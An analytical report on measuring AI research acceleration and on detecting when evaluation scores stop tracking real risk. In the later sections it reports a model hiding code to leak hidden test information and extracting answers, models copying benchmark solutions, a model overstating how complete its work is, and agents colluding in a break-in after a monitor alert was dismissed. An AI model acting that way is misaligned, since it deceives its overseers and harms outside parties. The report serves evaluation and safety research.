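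Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has met a textbook case of it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. If reviewing had taken 10% of research time and the extra code doubled the time spent reviewing, the overall speed-up in the example would fall from 1.37 to 1.20.

A staff survey can produce a much larger number from the same facts. A researcher who used to spend 30 of every 100 hours coding might still spend 30 hours with AI but produce ten times as much code. If asked how long her current work would take without AI, she can truthfully answer 370 hours, an uplift of 3.7. But without AI she wouldn't have written most of that code, because it wasn't worth the time. Under a common economic assumption, in which each activity keeps a constant share of the time, her research output would rise by a factor of 10^0.3, or about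 2. The estimated speed-up from the same tool could be 1.37, 2 or 3.7, depending on how much the extra code is worth.

This may explain part of a discrepancy in Anthropic's figures. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company put the overall effect on progress at less than a factor of two. METR commented in the September system card that the staff may have overestimated their productivity gain.

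The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nothing else limits the work. If computing power is the limit, faster coding may achieve nothing. A team with enough chips for 100 experiments a month can't run more just because the code is ready sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. AI assistants need chips too, and whatever they use is not available for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the assistance valuable, but the figure doesn't show how large the share has become.

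Progress can instead be limited by how well a team chooses its experiments. Suppose five of a team's 100 monthly experiments lead to an improvement. If AI lets the team run 200 more, but only 1% of the extra ones succeed, the team makes seven improvements. If AI helps the team choose better experiments, so that ten of the 100 succeed, progress doubles with no extra code or chips. The number of experiments would triple in the first case and stay the same in the second, so it would be a poor proxy for progress.

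The evidence on AI judgement is mixed. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But in METR's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement, an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments. It did much better than earlier Claude models in a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for such tasks. The speedrun is also a poor substitute for research in which feedback is rare and expensive, because it provides one clear number to improve.

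### Measurements further down the chain

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. Each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The models are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects developers' speed now, but it is still a strong reason to distrust self-reports.

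By contrast, METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Many developers refused to take part, or held back some of their tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so the true benefit was likely larger. In a METR survey three months later, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

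A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that developers authored 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) as at baseline. Counting pull requests is a step beyond counting lines of code, but pull requests vary in size, and a colleague still has to review each one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If the two figures describe the same developers, they fit the time formula with coding as about 36% of the work behind a release. An evaluator who measured only coding activity would have reported nearly a tripling. The study covers software projects, though, and releasing an app is at best analogous to making an advance in AI.

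In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. The study shows that a model can complete every engineering step without producing research that experts accept. Two cases can't establish a success rate, though, and because the agents worked alone, the study doesn't show how much the same models would help a researcher who supplied the judgement.

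### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that a model can meet in either of two ways. The first is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automation. For this second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration that it can attribute to AI.

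In its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, as it had for Claude Opus 5 in July. Its main evidence on replacement is its own daily use of Mythos 5.1, in which the model often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and ignores important instructions.

Anthropic also has an internal test called CoBench. It gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A language model then compares the answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. CoBench uses real work, a considerable advantage over public benchmarks, but it doesn't test how well a model chooses what to research. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below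 Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff find it somewhat more useful. A low score is evidence only about whether a model can replace researchers, and a model that can't replace a single senior researcher could still double the pace of a team that uses it well.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, Opus 5 scores 160.73, and the earlier Mythos 5 scores 159.46. All three are above the line fitted to models before Mythos Preview, but by similar amounts, so Anthropic interprets Mythos Preview as a single jump rather than the start of a steeper trend. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00, so the differences between the three scores are small compared with the uncertainty.

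The rest of the evidence is harder to check because Anthropic has redacted many of the other signs of acceleration it tracks from its public risk report. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 argument about automated research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some results of this internal monitoring among the non-public material METR received. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.1 could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold.

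Anthropic has become less confident in its conclusion. Its most concrete tests of research tasks are saturated, and it no longer runs them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described signs of acceleration in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

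### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

A steeper trend wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because developers have also been adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. If capabilities advance faster in a year when a company triples its chips, the extra chips may explain all of the speedup.

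A steady trend doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI either. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose a company's progress would have slowed to half its former pace this year, but AI doubled what its researchers could do. The trend line would stay straight, even though the company would be advancing twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic says that its use of recent models has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". A plot of capability over time can therefore show whether progress has doubled compared with the past, but not whether it is double what it would be without AI, which is what "AI-attributable" seems to require.

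The direct way to measure AI's contribution would be to take it away from randomly chosen teams. METR's follow-up shows how hard that has become, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more practical randomised trial, in which some researchers would get the newest model and others the one before it. This would measure how much one more step in capability helps, which is the quantity their theory requires, but it wouldn't measure AI's total effect.

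### When does acceleration sustain itself?

Better models help researchers find more efficient ways of training, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of research isn't sufficient, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. It also isn't necessary if AI makes the remaining human researchers productive enough.

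Their condition uses *elasticities*, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1*.

The first term compares growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given capability requires) with growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set this term to 1. For the third term, they estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At exactly that level, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency would lead to models that multiply research effort by 2.7, just enough to find the next such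 gain in the same time.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was close to zero. If the staff's report of a fourfold gain is right, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%, or about 4% if the true gain was only twofold. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the whole period to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

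They call this a very rough calibration. It takes the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of the first stage of training, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% implied by the staff survey. The conclusion would then depend on whether the staff had exaggerated. But companies have recently put far more computing into AI assistance, so research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the required gain again.

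An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the 16 points raised productivity fourfold in total, but the first ten raised it by only a fifth. Each of the last six would then have raised it by about 22%, well over the threshold, even though the average across all 16 was 9%.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may stall. If training has two necessary parts and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further gains on the first hardly matter. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts". They also think AI progress may accelerate first on narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as speeding up code, and much later or not at all on the broader abilities that matter to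 the economy. A developer's speedrun results could therefore improve every month without an advance in those broader abilities.

### Waiting for the outcome

A twofold acceleration is a more valid measure than the share of code written by AI, because it is close to the target outcome. But evaluators can confirm it only after it has happened. Anthropic admits that its indicators lag and that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.

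Suppose a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year and the rate doubles. After three months, the newest model is less than four points above the old trend, within the margin of error of a single score such as Mythos 5.1's. After six months, it is 7.5 points above, and the company has made a year's progress at the old rate. The company must then wait longer to see whether the faster rate lasts, and work out whether AI caused it.

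*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect late warning of self-amplifying AI progress. It compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above one when the gains each improvement brings to the next development cycle outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases, AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Rapid progress does not prove self-amplification either, because it can come from other sources, such as more chips, while the reproduction number is below one.

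Earlier warning has to come from quantities on the path to faster research. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report, among other things:

- the share of engineering tasks in the company's own codebase that a model can solve
- how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with those that people did
- spending on AI assistance compared with researchers' salaries
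- results of matched research tasks done by people, by AI, and by both together
- the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

The matched tasks are probably the most informative, because they directly compare results with and without AI. The spending figures are easier to collect but show only how much a company believes AI is worth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out whether computing limits progress: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

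A trial comparing two successive models would take more effort. If the times for similar tasks typically differ by a factor of two in either direction, the trial would need nearly 400 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain. A company with hundreds of engineers could collect that many in weeks, but the tasks would have to include the slow and uncertain parts of research as well as coding.

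Such measures will sometimes give false alarms. Developers already accept this in biology, where Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to models even when it isn't confident that they have crossed the threshold. It could do the same for automated research. When the early measures rise, it could tighten its monitoring and restrict what models can access inside the company, without waiting until it can show that the pace has doubled.

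## How is a mismatch between score and risk detected?

A proxy metric that once tracked a danger can stop tracking it. Evaluators can't detect this from the score alone, so they need a second measure of the target outcome. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that this measure mustn't reuse the first one's questions, grader or selection rule, because shared errors would make the two appear to agree. The second measure also has errors, so evaluators should repeat it before concluding that the proxy has failed.

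### Comparing the score with a later step

One sign of a mismatch is that a score keeps rising while a measure closer to the outcome rises more slowly or not at all. In the Active Site laboratory trial, for instance, novices with models got further through most tasks but didn't complete the core sequence more often.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked for this sign in programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug, changes the project's code, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden automated tests. On a real project, a maintainer would also have to accept the change.

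METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, approval was still on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some rejected fixes were merely untidy, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

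A constant gap is easy to correct for, but a widening one would mean that a given gain in the score meant less each year. The evidence for widening is weak. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so the gap doesn't show a limit on what they could do.

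### Checking how the model succeeded

The records of individual runs can show that a model reached the goal without using the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a task meant to measure whether a model can discover software flaws. If the model can find the flaw on the web, the task measures only whether it can exploit a known one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the change histories of the software projects used in the test.

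A shortcut like this makes the score too high in a proxy test, but in a simulation of a whole attack it shows that the attack doesn't require the skill. An attacker who can look up a published flaw that the victim never fixed doesn't need to discover a new one, so a model's low score on discovery is little reassurance.

### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators should also be suspicious when a reasonable change of procedure, such as a larger computing budget or a different scoring rule, greatly changes the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden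 tests. For another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

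Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, which explains why the interval is so wide.

The right way to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the threat model. If the worry is that a model will replace human researchers, a faked result should count as a failure. If the worry is cyberattack, breaking into the test environment is evidence of the relevant skill, although a time horizon for software tasks is a poor way to express it.

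METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This was a sensible fallback, but it assumes that skills correlate as they usually do, so it could miss a jump in a narrow set of skills.

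### A test with faulty questions

Saturation is another warning sign. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks to be highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were so close that the differences could be noise. Scores can bunch together well below 100%, and faulty questions are one possible reason.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

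They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

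The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had probably been trained on those problems.

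This kind of exposure helps a model more when questions are faulty, because a model that can't work out an unstated name may still remember it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

Other estimates of the fault rate are lower. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of problems are invalid. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers looked for correct fixes that the tests had rejected. METR's method can therefore miss a faulty test if the model's fix was also bad. The sample of 27 is also small, so the true share could be as high as 19%.

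The same two faults in a test of dangerous capabilities would push the score in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct work understate a model's capability and memorised answers overstate it, so a score can look plausible even when both errors are large. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation after finding flaws in about 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder.

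### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so selecting an extreme score also tends to select an extreme error. Suppose a developer tests 20 training snapshots of a model for hazardous knowledge and releases the one with the lowest score. If all 20 are equally hazardous and the error has a standard deviation of two points, the chosen snapshot's score will be 3.7 points too low on average.

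This effect is usually mild, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can become severe if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the top scorers, higher scores can then correspond to worse results on the goal. Cheating might produce such errors, since it makes a huge difference on a few tasks and none on most others.

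In the *extremal* variant, the relation between proxy and goal stops holding outside the range where people observed it. An evaluator might find that, among models scoring between 20% and 60% on a cyber test, each extra ten points saves criminals a tenth of their labour. That rule may be useless for a model that scores 95% and can run the whole attack alone.

The *causal* variant matters most for dangerous capability evaluation, because developers don't merely choose among models but also train them. Someone intervenes to improve the proxy, and the intervention breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms:

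- Someone changes the measurement directly, like a teacher who alters a pupil's marks. Training a model on a benchmark's answers has much the same effect.
- Someone changes a step between the goal and the measurement. If skill in the laboratory leads to clear written advice, and clear advice earns marks, a developer can raise the score by training the model to write more clearly, with no gain in skill.
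- Someone changes a shared cause. If developers bring all their models up to a similar level of general ability, scores and dangerous skills may both rise, but they will correlate less, because differences in general ability had produced much of the correlation.

Training on the proxy can also lower the score without reducing the danger, which is worse for safety. Suppose a developer removes from the training data the facts behind a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and the model's score falls from 70% to 30%. If the model can still look up those facts and can reason about a failed experiment as well as it did before, it is about as useful to an attacker with internet access as it was before. The developer could still report the lower score as a large safety improvement.

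A causal proxy offers some protection against a mismatch, because a model that becomes worse at the step holding attackers back is less useful to them. But a developer can still change the score on a test of that step without changing the ability, so evaluators need new tasks that the developer hasn't trained on. They can also test the model before and after the training, both on the proxy and on a separate task closer to the harm. If only the proxy score changes, it has probably stopped tracking the risk.

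In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a developer can train its model to do badly on the one test that a regulator uses to decide whether to require safeguards. The training could be the same as in the biology example, but here the developer deceives a regulator rather than itself. Models may also recognise tests or deliberately underperform on them.

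The variant responsible for a mismatch is often hard to identify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a scoring model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. This is a causal failure, but the paper predicts that it would look much like a regressional one in its experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore accepts causal conclusions only from studies that change something, such as the training, and measure both the proxy and the target.

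### What a weak proxy costs

When a test comes apart from the danger, a "safe" result becomes weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test raises a false alarm for 30% of harmless models. By Bayes' rule,

*chance of danger after a "safe" result = (0.2 × miss rate) / (0.2 × miss rate + 0.8 × 0.7)*.

If the test misses one dangerous model in ten, a "safe" result leaves a 3.4% chance that the model is dangerous. If it misses four in ten, the chance is 12.5%, not much better than the 20% the evaluators assumed before the test.

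How much this matters depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Gekker and colleagues note that an overly strict test is also harmful, because it restricts useful models and can reduce the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears. Suppose missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as applying safeguards to a harmless one. A developer should then leave the safeguards off only if the chance of danger is below about 5%, and only the better test can justify that decision.

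Evaluators seldom know the miss rate. To estimate it, they need models they already know are dangerous, perhaps from a full simulation of an attack. Even if a test caught ten such models out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, and at that rate a model rated "safe" would still have an 8.5% chance of being dangerous.

### Incidents as outcome data

Real incidents are closer to the target outcome than any test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards and also got into other outside systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Redwood Research attributes about 5% of the activity to Sol.

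Tests had already shown several of the abilities involved. Models had exploited flaws in real software and carried out long attacks across simulated networks, and METR had reported Sol's cheating in June. But OpenAI designed most of its evaluations to keep agents apart, so those tests didn't measure what a large group could do together. In July, the agents found ways to exchange messages and pooled their work, achieving much more than any one of them might have alone.

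The solve rate was a poor guide to this danger. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks were helping to break into a company, though an evaluator might have taken their failures as a sign of the models' limits. According to OpenAI, the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

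Capability tests also don't measure how quickly people will stop a model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

A single incident can disprove a claim that something is impossible, such as that AI agents can't break into a real company without a human directing them, but it can't show how often such break-ins will happen. To estimate that, evaluators would need to know how many comparable runs ended harmlessly, and how much the reduced safeguards and unusually heavy use of computing contributed to the break-in.

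A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence still. If only one break-in in five is reported, a year with three break-ins has a 51% chance of producing no reports. Evaluators can learn more by recording near misses and comparing every incident with their threat models to see which steps their tests covered.

### What to do about a mismatch

If the score and the outcome still rise and fall together but the score is too high, evaluators can adjust it down. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests, so a model that scores 60% would have about 30% of its fixes accepted. The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the correction may be wrong for later models.

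If the test leaves out part of the path to harm, evaluators should add a measure of that part. Based on the July incident, they could test groups of agents that can communicate, and record how long human monitors take to notice and stop them.

If the test misses too many dangerous models, evaluators can lower the threshold at which it raises an alarm, but with a weak proxy this causes many more false alarms. If the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the miss rate from 40% to 10% would raise the false alarm rate from 30% to about 69%. Among 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, the test would then miss two dangerous models instead of eight, but flag about 55 harmless ones instead of 24. A model that passed would still have a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, because far fewer harmless models would pass.

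That is above the 5% limit in the earlier example, so the developer would have to stop using the result to rule out danger. Batalis suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. This test could still show that a model can do a hard task, if the model solves it honestly. But to justify releasing a model that the test labels "safe", the developer would need other grounds, such as safeguards that would hold even if the model were dangerous.
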